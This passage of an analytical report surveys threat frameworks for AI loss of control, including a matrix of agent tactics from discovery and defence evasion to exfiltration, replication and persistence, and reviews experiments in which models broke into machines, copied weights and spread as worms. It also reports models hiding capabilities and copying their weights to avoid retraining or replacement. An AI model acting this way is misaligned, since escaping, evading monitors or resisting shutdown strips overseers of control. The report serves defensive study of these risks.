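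*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) says that ATLAS relies on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones, covers the coordination of agents incompletely, and does not prescribe controls. Its comparison of frameworks gives ATLAS a "no" for systems with multiple agents or tools, and Cisco's own framework a "yes" on all seven dimensions. Cisco has an obvious interest in that result, and the "no" is hard to reconcile with the techniques about agents' tools that MITRE had added to ATLAS three months earlier.

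The criticism about documented attacks is fairer, although ATLAS doesn't require a technique to have been used in a real attack. Since September 2025, MITRE has given techniques one of three maturity levels: "feasible" if they have worked in research, "demonstrated" if they have worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if they have been used in a real attack. Somebody must therefore have made a technique work before ATLAS will include it. That rule is sensible for a bank deciding what to defend against this year, but it is a drawback for anyone studying self-exfiltration, because some of the most important steps may never have happened.

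Although Cisco's framework is forward-looking, none of its 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques covers a model that copies its own weights. One objective is model theft, but the entries under it concern attackers who extract or reconstruct a model.

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) trace such gaps to assumptions that suit traditional software, for instance that a program follows a fixed course and that defenders can recognise hostile inputs. They scored 16 AI security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems and found five threats that none of the frameworks addressed. They generated the list of threats by prompting an AI model and had an expert review the output, so the scores depend on the quality of that list.

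### The Loss of Control Threat Matrix

In April 2026, a cybersecurity practitioner published *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*. The matrix borrows its structure from ATT&CK, with the AI agent as the attacker. It treats the agent as an intelligent insider threat, like an employee who misuses the access that comes with the job.

A closed model working as an agent on a developer's systems starts out much like a human insider. Like Anna, it has working credentials and a legitimate reason to be there. Security teams can draw on their experience with human insiders, whose techniques MITRE CTID records in a separate knowledge base. It includes dozens of sequences in which an insider with a malicious purpose took actions that each looked harmless, such as compressing files. An agent's ordinary work consists largely of such actions, so its harmful sequences could be at least as hard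 to distinguish as a human insider's.

*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) argues more broadly that personnel security, the field concerned with vetting and supervising staff, can inform work on AI insiders. Not all of it will carry over, because part of MITRE CTID's knowledge base consists of observable attributes of human insiders that have no clear equivalent in a model. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones because they will be better at learning to avoid detection. But developers, unlike employers, can record everything a model reads and writes while it runs on their servers, although somebody still has to examine the records.

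The matrix contains 25 techniques under six tactics: discovery, defence evasion, resource acquisition, exfiltration, replication and persistence. The order reflects a general progression towards loss of control, but the author says it isn't strict and that tactics can overlap or run at the same time. Defence evasion is a single tactic here, although MITRE split its own version in the same month.

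Every entry lists the tactic, the technique, a label for how much of the technique agents have managed, a sentence or two on their current ability, the evidence, and suggested mitigations. The entry for copying model weights, for example, has the label "partial". According to the entry, models have managed this under simple security setups but struggle against several layers of protection. The mitigations include encrypting the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the network.

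The four labels are

- full, where agents have completed the technique from beginning to end;
- partial, where they have performed part of it;
- theoretical, where other writers have proposed it as a possibility;
- proposed, where the author of the matrix has done so.

| Tactic | Full | Partial | Theoretical | Proposed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Defence evasion | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
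| Resource acquisition | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Exfiltration | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Replication | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Persistence | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| All | 4 | 15 | 2 | 4 | 25 |

Persistence has the most techniques and the least evidence, with five of its seven entries marked theoretical or proposed. Those five and one entry under replication would have no maturity level in ATLAS, which requires that somebody has made a technique work. Including them lets defenders prepare for a step before it happens, but it also mixes conjecture with observed behaviour in the matrix, and a reader who skips the labels could easily take all 25 techniques to be equally real.

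The labels in the matrix show how much of a technique an agent completed, while the maturity levels in MITRE's ATLAS show the setting in which the technique worked, from a research laboratory to a real attack. A technique that an agent completed in an artificial test could therefore be labelled "full" in the matrix but only "feasible" in ATLAS.

All four "full" entries cite a 2025 Anthropic report on an espionage campaign in which a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model Claude. Two of them also cite the 2023 tests by Kinniment and colleagues. The campaign is good evidence of what a model can do in real networks. But people chose the targets and started the operation, so it is weak evidence of whether a model would do any of this on its own initiative.

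The "partial" label covers a very wide range. One entry has it although its description reports near-zero success, while another with scores near 0% is marked theoretical. A defender would learn more from the descriptions and cited tests than from the labels.

The author acknowledges most of these limits. The matrix is a first version and explicitly not exhaustive, and the author, who has no formal training in AI safety, expects specialists to find gaps and mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from controlled tests in which models were often explicitly told to attempt the behaviour, and the author warns against reading the labels as claims about real deployments. Many of the tests were at least a year old, so current models can probably do more. The author recommends rechecking the labels after every major model release, and later tests have made some of them out of date.

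The matrix assumes an agent that is both very capable and actively working against its developer, so it can't be used to judge how likely such an agent is. It doesn't specify which permissions, tools and network connections the agent starts with, so each technique applies only if the agent has the access it needs. It also describes the developer's security only loosely, in order to cover everything from basic access controls to protection against hostile states. The matrix therefore applies to many deployments, but developers can't tell from it whether their own agents could get from discovery to exfiltration.

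The matrix is more useful for identifying who would have to act. The author says developers can address discovery and defence evasion with technical and organisational controls on their own systems. By the time the agent reaches replication and persistence, it may be running on somebody else's computers, and cloud companies may be the only organisations able to see it and shut it down. The author therefore recommends that developers agree on procedures with those companies in advance.

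In June 2026 Google DeepMind published a roadmap that, as The Stack reported, extends the ATT&CK approach to misaligned AI with TRAIT&R, a "Taxonomy of Rogue AI Tactics and Routines".

### How well do models of human attackers fit?

Catalogues are only one part of threat intelligence, the work of profiling attackers so that defenders know what to expect. *Signals in the Noise* uses interviews with 14 specialists in fields including security, digital investigation and AI safety to examine how much of this work would apply to an AI agent. It concludes that existing methods are a useful but partial foundation, and that some of the standard models apply to AI agents much better than others.

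They rate the Cyber Kill Chain lowest. It divides an attack into a series of phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, but an AI agent's behaviour may not follow a fixed order. One interviewee thought it might be "scattered", with no recognisable campaign behind it. This objection to the Kill Chain is fair, but it is weaker against attack graphs, which don't prescribe an order of phases. An arrow in an attack graph depends only on its preconditions, so even an agent that behaves erratically cannot copy a file it has no means of reading.

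ATT&CK does better, though the authors consider its existing techniques highly specific to human attack patterns. They would keep its structure, a searchable table of observable behaviours, and fill it with new techniques drawn from documented AI cases. The Loss of Control matrix is an early attempt at something similar, though much of its content comes from tests and conjecture.

The authors rely most on the Diamond Model, which describes an attack through four connected features: the adversary, its capabilities, its infrastructure and its victim. They chose it partly because analysts can fill in some features while knowing little about the others. Capabilities and infrastructure remain useful for describing an AI agent, since it has to run somewhere and its actions have visible effects. The adversary is harder to describe because an agent has no ideology, associates or history of communications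 to investigate. Investigators can initially trace the agent to the laboratory that trained it and the deployment that gave it access, but that connection weakens as the agent acquires its own infrastructure.

The model fits even less well when an organisation legitimately deploys an agent that gradually exceeds its remit. Nobody has broken in, there may be no single incident to investigate, and the organisation is both the operator and the victim. Someone has to judge from the agent's behaviour whether anything has gone wrong, and a list of unauthorised logins would not settle the question.

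The interviewees disagreed about whether comparing a rogue AI to human attackers is useful. One experienced investigator called the comparison "more restrictive than helpful". Even when a Russian-backed group is newly discovered, investigators can draw on decades of writing about what such groups want and how they operate. They would have nothing comparable for a rogue AI, which the investigator likened to an alien invasion. Another interviewee thought the comparison worth keeping as long as analysts state which assumptions they are carrying over. The authors point out that the investigator's objection applies mainly to an agent that has already escaped. If the agent is still inside a company, its task, permissions and chain of supervisors are known, which helps an investigator.

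This suggests that ATT&CK's techniques may carry over to rogue models reasonably well, but its records of groups and campaigns much less so. A stolen password opens the same systems whoever uses it, and interviewees saw almost no observable difference between autonomous and human-directed AI at the level of single actions. But a bank that prioritises its defences by looking up who attacks banks would find no equivalent record for escaped models. Interviewees also expected differences to appear across a whole attack. For example, human attackers often buy stolen credentials or share infrastructure with others, while an AI agent could do all the work itself.

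The authors also argue that an AI agent's goals may be hard to infer. Analysts usually explain an attacker's aims in terms of money, politics or ideology, but an agent pursuing a badly specified objective might have aims that fit none of these. The authors cite an agent that had to get its code accepted by a software project and responded to a rejection by trying to damage the reviewer's reputation. This example is weaker than they suggest, because attacking a critic is a familiar human reaction. A better reason for caution is that even developers cannot fully explain their models' decisions. An outside analyst could mistake ordinary optimisation for malice, or overlook a harmful pattern because it resembles nothing in the records.

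Speed is a problem for analysts as well. Interviewees cited an agent that worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, and a more capable one might finish acquiring resources before investigators had assembled the evidence. Investigators would also have to identify the cause of any odd activity, which could come from a misaligned agent, an agent controlled by a human attacker, or a normal agent in unusual conditions. The existing models provide no established way to tell these apart.

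Analysts can rely less on records of past attackers if they decide in advance which signs would precede an event and watch for them. Intelligence agencies call this method indications and warning, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes it for AI. *Signals in the Noise* organises its table of observable behaviours by the institute's seven indicators, which include deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources. The method still requires a threat model, because analysts need some idea of how a loss of control would unfold to choose the signs.

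These conclusions have had little testing. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and its authors knew of no confirmed case of the kind it describes. The findings about how AI attacks would differ from human ones are based on interviews with only three people.

One proposed addition to ATT&CK is a tactic called "Capability Concealment", for an agent that gives its overseers plausible explanations while hiding the extent of what it is doing. Human intruders deceive people too, but they don't usually take a series of tests that determine how closely the defenders will watch them. The Loss of Control matrix puts similar behaviour, including deliberate underperformance on tests, under defence evasion. Whether it deserves its own tactic is partly a question of classification, but the behaviour also affects the matrix's other entries, because most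 of their labels rest on test results and would be too low if a model hid its abilities. According to the matrix, models can underperform in this way when researchers prompt or train them to, but evidence that they do so spontaneously outside controlled settings remains limited.

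## What have tests of autonomous replication found?

Most labels in the Loss of Control matrix are based on tests, and the results have changed a great deal since METR's first tests in 2023. Since late 2024, several teams have reported that models can install working copies of themselves, or of another model, on a second machine. In each case, the researchers told the model to do this and prepared the machines, usually by giving the model access or building in a known weakness.

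Some of these tests are component tests, which evaluate a single step, such as renting a server. Others are end-to-end tests, in which the model must complete every step to pass. A model can do well on component tests but poorly on end-to-end tests, partly because small failure rates accumulate across steps and partly because the model has to carry what it learns in one step into the next.

### The separate steps of replication

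The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a set of component tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. They cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it, and persisting there. In one task the model must pass the identity checks that financial services require of new customers, and in another it must buy computing power from a cloud provider. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model. It doesn't publish the details of its high-risk tasks.

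These 11 evaluations showed the rise in replication capability mentioned earlier. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The five top-scoring models in the third quarter of 2025 did best at the early stages of obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to replicate onto the computers and keep access to them.

A model that averages 60% across separate tasks can be much less than 60% likely to replicate, because it must complete every step in a path. Suppose a path has four steps and the model completes each with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the path is 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13. If it completes the first two steps with probability 0.9 and the last two with probability 0.3, the average is still 0.6, but the chance of completing the path is 0.9² × 0.3² ≈ 0.07. These numbers are invented,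 but the second case broadly resembles AISI's results, which were strong in the early stages and weak in the later ones.

AISI describes the tasks as simplified versions of the real actions. It considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the actions in sequence and undetected. But the scores may be too low, since AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do, and the newest models in the report date from October 2025.

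Models might also have hidden their abilities, which would make the scores misleading, as the previous section described. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests for signs of deliberate underperformance. It found no model reasoning about intending to do badly, although in a few cases a model noticed that it was being tested and acted differently. This is only partly reassuring, because the monitor could read only what the models wrote down.

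### Copying onto a machine that is already open

The first widely discussed end-to-end result came from Fudan University in Shanghai. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reported that two AI systems had replicated themselves without human assistance, at a time when OpenAI and Google were reporting the lowest level of risk for their own leading models. Ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, and critics pointed out that the models had only copied some files and started some programs inside a machine the researchers had given them, in roughly 30 steps of a kind that language models handle well.

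The same university's larger March 2025 study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 systems, each running a different model in the same harness. The researchers told each system to replicate itself but not how to do it. They ran ten trials per system and reset the environment before each one. The largest models had two hours per trial.

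In each trial, the system had to reach four milestones: log in to the target device, transfer the weights and code, install and start the model, and start the agent program. A trial succeeded if the model and the agent program were both running on the target and answering requests. The new copy also had to keep working without the original, so the researchers mainly chose models with downloadable weights.

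Eleven of the 32 systems replicated themselves at least once. The smallest of these models had 14 billion parameters and succeeded in 10% of trials, while one with 123 billion succeeded in 70%. Air and colleagues cite the same study as finding a 70% rate for a model with 32 billion parameters, so size was not the only factor. The researchers saw replication only in models that averaged above 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability.

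Ten trials are too few to show that a system cannot replicate itself. A system with a 10% chance of success per trial, the rate observed for the smallest successful model, would fail all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Some of the 21 systems that never succeeded would probably have done so with more trials, so 11 is better treated as the minimum number of systems that can replicate themselves.

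The Fudan researchers argue that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had been too optimistic, and that details of the harness, which neither company had published, could explain the difference in results. Their own harness prompted the model to plan three steps ahead and to list what it still lacked. This may well have helped, but the tests also differed. The companies had tested whether their own closed models could complete a range of sub-tasks, so both sets of results can be right.

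The critics' main objection still applies to the larger study. The study's definition of self-replication covers only devices the system can already access, so the login at the first milestone was not a break-in. In the payroll example, this is like testing what Anna could do after she had reached the payroll server. The study is good evidence that fairly small models could install and start a copy of themselves by early 2025, but it did not test whether they could reach a machine that somebody was trying to keep them out of.

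### Breaking in before copying

Air and colleagues also required the agent to break into its target. In their main experiments, the agent and target ran in separate containers (isolated software environments) on one server. The target hosted a web application with a single weakness of a common type and none of the layers of defence a real company would normally add. They named the target in the prompt and told the agent to take full control of it and set up a copy of the model there, but the agent had to find the weakness itself.

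Each Qwen model ran as two agents so that neither would exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. The first agent broke in and then started the second, which did the copying. Claude and GPT did everything with one agent and copied Qwen's weights instead of their own. A run succeeded only if it reached the last of the eight milestones, an answer from the new copy.

| Model | Runs | Runs without a refusal | Full control of target | Weights copied | Working copy |
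|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 85 | 77 | 22 | 0 |
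| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 (33%) |

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused, which raises some models' rates considerably. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, and counting those as failures would lower its rate from 19% to 7%. GPT-5.4's rate would fall from 33% to 15%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 81% to 72%.

Leaving out refusals is reasonable in a test of capability, since a refusal doesn't show that the model would have failed. Refusals were also too inconsistent to count as a defence. Qwen3.5-122B refused none of 114 runs in one later experiment and 327 of 421 in another. Air and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the prompt named a target.

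The clearest result is the rise in success rates from one version of a model to the next, because the team ran the same test on each. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working copy in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81%. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 reached 33% in March 2026.

Comparisons between the families are less reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-122B had different harnesses, and only Qwen had to hand the work to a second agent, so the gap between Claude's 81% and Qwen's 19% doesn't come from the models alone. Qwen3.6-27B appears to have done better than Qwen3.5-122B, but each had fewer than 50 runs, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (about 22–47% and 10–33%). The smaller model also had less data to copy and needed one GPU instead of two.

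Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets were weak. The targets lacked defences, and each stored a working login for its own machine in a place an intruder could read after exploiting the vulnerability. Real web applications rarely do this, and a real intruder would usually need further steps to reach the operating system. The agents also knew where to find the targets, which had suitable GPUs and enough disk space. The team thinks the main obstacle outside a laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with GPUs.

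However, the team did not train any model for the task or adjust the harness to suit a particular one, and doing either might raise the success rates. The figures are therefore useful for comparing models on an easy path, but they are neither an upper nor a lower limit on success rates on a real network.

### How the stage rates combine

Qwen3.5-122B's 19% is the product of the success rates at each stage. Of its 47 runs without a refusal, 30 gained full control of the target (64%), 12 found the model files (26%) and 9 produced a working copy (19%). Dividing each count by the one before it gives the conditional rates, meaning the chance of passing a stage for runs that have reached it:

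- full control: 30/47 ≈ 0.64;
- model files found, given full control: 12/30 = 0.40;
- working copy, given the model files: 9/12 = 0.75.

Their product is 0.64 × 0.40 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19. (Starting from the rounded percentages gives 0.41 and 0.73 for the last two, which is only a rounding difference.) In symbols, with A for full control, F for finding the files and W for a working copy,

P(W) = P(A) × P(F | A) × P(W | F).

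The formula holds here because every run that produced a working copy had passed the earlier stages. Unlike the calculation for the payroll office, it does not require the steps to be independent, because each rate comes only from runs that had passed the earlier stages and so already reflects any dependence between stages. Multiplying success rates from separate component tests would be less reliable, because in those tests the model starts each step from a clean position set up by the researchers.

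The middle rate is the lowest, and most of the loss occurred when one agent handed the work to the other. Of the 30 runs that gained full control, only 15 started the second agent, and 12 of those 15 found Qwen's files. The rate of 0.40 is therefore 0.50 × 0.80.

If the second agent had started every time and the other rates had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been 0.64 × 0.80 × 0.75 ≈ 0.38, twice the actual figure. The other rates might have been lower, though, because the first agent may already have been in difficulty in the 15 runs where the second never started. Even so, a low rate that depends on a fault in the harness should not reassure defenders much. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the second agent started to similar causes, such as running out of room for text or transfers that took too long.

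Other models failed at different stages. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but copied the weights in only 8. GPT-5 took control in 45 of the 47 runs it didn't refuse and copied the weights in 20, but it never started the model, so its final score was 0%. That score alone could make GPT-5 seem harmless. How often a model takes control is probably more useful to a security team, since an intruder with full control of a server can do plenty of damage without installing anything.

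The conditional rates are also much less certain than they look. With 9 successes in 12 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the last rate is about 0.47 to 0.91. Repeating the experiment could easily change how the stages rank by difficulty.

A fixed list of milestones doesn't always match the paths that agents take, either. In a later experiment with a different target, 107 runs gained full control of the machine, but only 90 had passed the previous milestone, logging in. The target's weakness let some agents skip the login. Dividing 107 by 90 gives a rate of 119%, which can't be a probability. A logical attack graph can handle this case because it can include two separate derivations of the same fact, here full control.

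### Copies that make further copies

A copy that can make more copies is much more worrying than one that can't, so Air and colleagues tested whether copies could make more. They saved the state of a machine after a successful run, then used the copy on it to attack a new target with a different weakness. Qwen3.5-122B's copies succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9%) against the second target and in 6 of the 94 runs they didn't refuse (6%) against the third.

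Each of these experiments began from a working copy, so the rates are also conditional on having one. A chain with one attempt at each target would produce three copies with probability 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001. An actual copy could keep trying, and at a success rate of 6% it would need about 17 attempts on average to produce one more copy. A population of copies grows only if each produces more than one before somebody shuts it down.

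The team also ran a chain without saved states, on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine. It broke into the second, installed a copy of itself and passed on the prompt, and the new copy did the same to the third. The third copy was running 2 hours and 41 minutes after the start, and the researchers then stopped the experiment. No human intervened during the run, but the researchers had prepared a vulnerable target for each stage and made sure each copy could find the next one. They report launching the chain once, successfully, which shows that such a chain is possible but not how often one would work.

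Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts doubted self-replication was an immediate threat. They saw the size of modern models as the biggest practical obstacle, since moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. One said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself because of the resources it would need.

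This is convincing for the largest models but less so for the model in the four-machine chain, which ran on a single GPU. It also depends on somebody watching the traffic and finding it unusual. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI models, and that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. That median covers all kinds of intrusion, most of them presumably much less noticeable than copying a 119-gigabyte model, so the comparison probably makes detection look harder than it would be.

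### A worm on a network of 33 machines

In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto and elsewhere tested an AI worm on a larger and more varied network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes 15 seven-day runs on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. The researchers had given each machine common real-world weaknesses. The worm used an open-weight model that fits on one GPU. The researchers have withheld details of how the worm works and restrict access to its code.

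On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access on 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chain reached seven generations of copies, and the average run reached about five. Three of the vulnerabilities the worm exploited became public only after the model's training ended.

The paper also reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% figure equals 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified, which makes it another conditional rate. If each identified vulnerability represents one machine, the stages combine as 0.95 × 0.74 × 0.88 ≈ 0.62.

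"Copied itself" has a looser meaning here than it did for Palisade. Many devices were too small to run the model, so they ran the rest of the worm and relied on a copy of the model on another captured machine. The figure of 20.4 machines is therefore a fair measure of how far the worm spread, but some of those machines lacked their own weights, which Air and colleagues require for a complete copy.

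The objection about weak targets applies here too, because the researchers planted the weaknesses. The 62% average on this network can't be used as an estimate for a company that keeps its software up to date. But the worm's task was harder than that of Palisade's agents in one important respect, because it started with no information about the network's layout or which machines had which weaknesses. The study is therefore better evidence about discovery than Palisade's.

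Guan and colleagues deliberately left out anything that would have helped the worm hide, and they built in features to contain it. This was responsible, but it means their results don't show whether the worm could spread while defenders were looking for it. Monotonic attack graphs have the same gap because they leave out defenders' responses to the intruder.

Guan and colleagues also question earlier evaluations in which small models did badly. They think those models could reason well enough but lacked specialised knowledge, and that a good harness can make up for much of this. If they are right, a test that uses a simple harness will underestimate what a skilled person could do with the same model. The underestimate would matter less for an agent acting on its own initiative, which starts with whatever harness its developer gave it.

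### Small and cheap devices

Palisade's agents needed targets with data-centre GPUs, which are still uncommon on the open internet. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two Anthropic researchers, concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to replicate across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

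In one of several experiments, researchers had a 9-billion-parameter model try to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on 8 of the 9 types tested. Another experiment tested whether cheap devices could run a useful model. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory to hold it.

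The divided model worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). At that speed, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 43 minutes. An agent reasoning before every action would need days for a task that the same model could finish in about an hour on a proper server. Zhou and Freeman accept that such a replicator might be slow, with the number of copies taking days to double.

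The end-to-end test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, on a network isolated from the internet. The researchers placed an agent on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman report that models stronger than GLM-5.2 can also do it. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

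The forecast of "months" assumes that small models keep improving at their past rate, in which case they would match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026. The researchers call this a rough estimate. Nolan also reports that when small models left notes for their successors, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation of copies to as much as 84% in later ones. This is a modest example of the "adaptation" in METR's original phrase, since later copies did better without any change to the weights.

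Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, as saying that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim. Kurtzer objected that Anthropic's testing software had launched the agents, that the researchers had explicitly told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register's Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

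The missing login is the most serious of Kurtzer's three points for studying attack paths. An agent that can enter every machine freely does not need to escalate privileges, so the test covered only what happens after access. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this and call their result an upper bound on real-world success. The objection to the explicit instruction is weaker, because capability tests normally include instructions and a criminal releasing a worm would also give them.

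The emulated devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, so the model that directed the copying ran on a separate server throughout. This limitation is even harder to reconcile with the post's title. GLM-5.2 must have installed a smaller model on the devices, and the experiments did not show that this model could continue the process by itself. The result resembles Claude installing Qwen, and switching off the server would have ended the operation. The experiments do suggest that cheap hardware is a smaller barrier than it seemed, but a small model that spreads across such devices on its own was still a forecast in October.

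### Tests without an instruction to replicate

Kurtzer's complaint about explicit instructions is stronger when people cite these studies as evidence that models will escape without being told to. A few experiments have tested that claim directly by giving a model a different task and a reason to copy itself.

In one such scenario, run by the Fudan researchers, the system was working on an unrelated task when it came across signs that people intended to shut it down. In some runs it then copied itself to another machine without being told to. In a separate scenario the researchers instructed the system to avoid being shut down, and it sometimes did so by replicating. The second result is much weaker evidence that the system tends to replicate on its own, because the researchers had given it a reason to.

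Air and colleagues summarise three more experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, the model tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told that a new model would replace them. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure, and over half tried to replicate.

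In the first experiment's control condition, the same model with the same opportunity hardly ever tried to leave when it had no reason to. This is consistent with AISI's report of no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, which also gave models no such reason. The experiments show that particular situations can produce attempts. To estimate how often a deployed agent would try, a developer would also need to know how often its agents meet such situations, which laboratory tests cannot measure.

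## Which steps do the tests leave out?

None of the published replication tests covers every step a closed model would have to take to leave its developer's control and keep running. Each team tested some of the steps and supplied the rest, usually for practical reasons. The supplied steps differ between studies, so two teams can both report "self-replication" after testing different sets of steps.

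So far, this report has mentioned *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) only through another paper's summary. The study ran 21 models as agents on a cluster, a group of machines managed by one piece of software. In one scenario, the agent had to keep an online service fast as demand rose, and adding copies of itself was a correct solution. In the other, an automated process kept removing copies of the agent's service, and the agent had to keep the service available. The task instructions did not mention replication.

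### Six tests compared

In the table below, "in sequence" means the model had to complete the stage as part of a longer run. "Alone" means the researchers tested the stage separately, and "given" means they supplied it. "Not tested" means the published description includes no test of the stage.

| Stage | AISI | Fudan | Zhang and colleagues | Air and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Zhou and Freeman |
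|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Not tested | Given | Given | Given | In sequence | In sequence |
| Gaining access | Not tested | Given | Given | In sequence | In sequence | Given |
| Getting resources | Alone | Given | Given | Given | Given | Given |
| Copying weights | Alone | In sequence | Given | In sequence | Alone | In sequence |
| Starting a copy | Alone | In sequence | In sequence | In sequence | In sequence | In sequence |
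| Staying in operation | Alone | Alone | In sequence | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Facing active defenders | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Several of these entries are judgement calls. Breaking into a machine counts as gaining access, so "getting resources" covers only other ways of obtaining money or computing power. The AISI column is based on the four areas where AISI reports results. AISI's tasks on obtaining weights may include some breaking in, but it gives no separate score for that.

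In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the agent requested another copy from the management software, which did the copying. The closed models in the study ran on outside servers throughout, so their new copies contained no weights.

In the 15 main runs of Guan and colleagues' worm, a shared pool of GPUs ran the model for every copy, instead of GPUs on the captured machines, because the researchers had only 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once. They tested the missing step separately, and the worm installed and started a working model along with its own program in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). They think the shared pool did not inflate how far the worm spread, but may have made it spread faster.

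Only 13 of the table's 42 entries are "in sequence", and five of those are in the row for starting a copy. No column has an unbroken run of "in sequence" entries from discovery to a working copy. Facing active defenders is the only stage that none of the six tests covers. The "given" entries are easier to overlook than this gap, because a reader who sees a successful end-to-end result may assume that the model did everything.

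### What the researchers supply

Access is the most obvious thing researchers supply. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) describes Anthropic's October tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

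Even where the model had to break in, the researchers made sure that it could by giving every machine in the worm's network at least one exploitable weakness and letting every machine contact every other. Guan and colleagues call this layout a worst case and say that their results do not measure whether the worm could find a few weak machines in a mostly well-defended network. On a real network, attackers spend much of their effort on machines that turn out to have no usable weakness, and these tests leave that effort out.

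Outside services are usually simulated or simplified too, as in AISI's tasks on buying computing power and passing identity checks. The worm's machines appeared to have internet access, but a local server supplied files that the researchers had stored in advance. This is justified because nobody should let a worm contact the real internet or test an agent by having it deceive a real bank. But a simulated bank or cloud company does only what the researchers built it to do, whereas a real one can become suspicious a week later and close the account.

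None of these tests involved a closed model's weights protected by its developer's real defences. The Fudan and Palisade agents copied open weights, and AISI tests how well models obtain weights only on simplified tasks. The largest models that copied their own weights in the Fudan and Palisade tests had about 123 billion parameters. According to Nolan, some leading models may have more than 5 trillion, about 40 times as many. The published tests therefore provide the least evidence about obtaining the weights, the step that separates a closed model from an open one.

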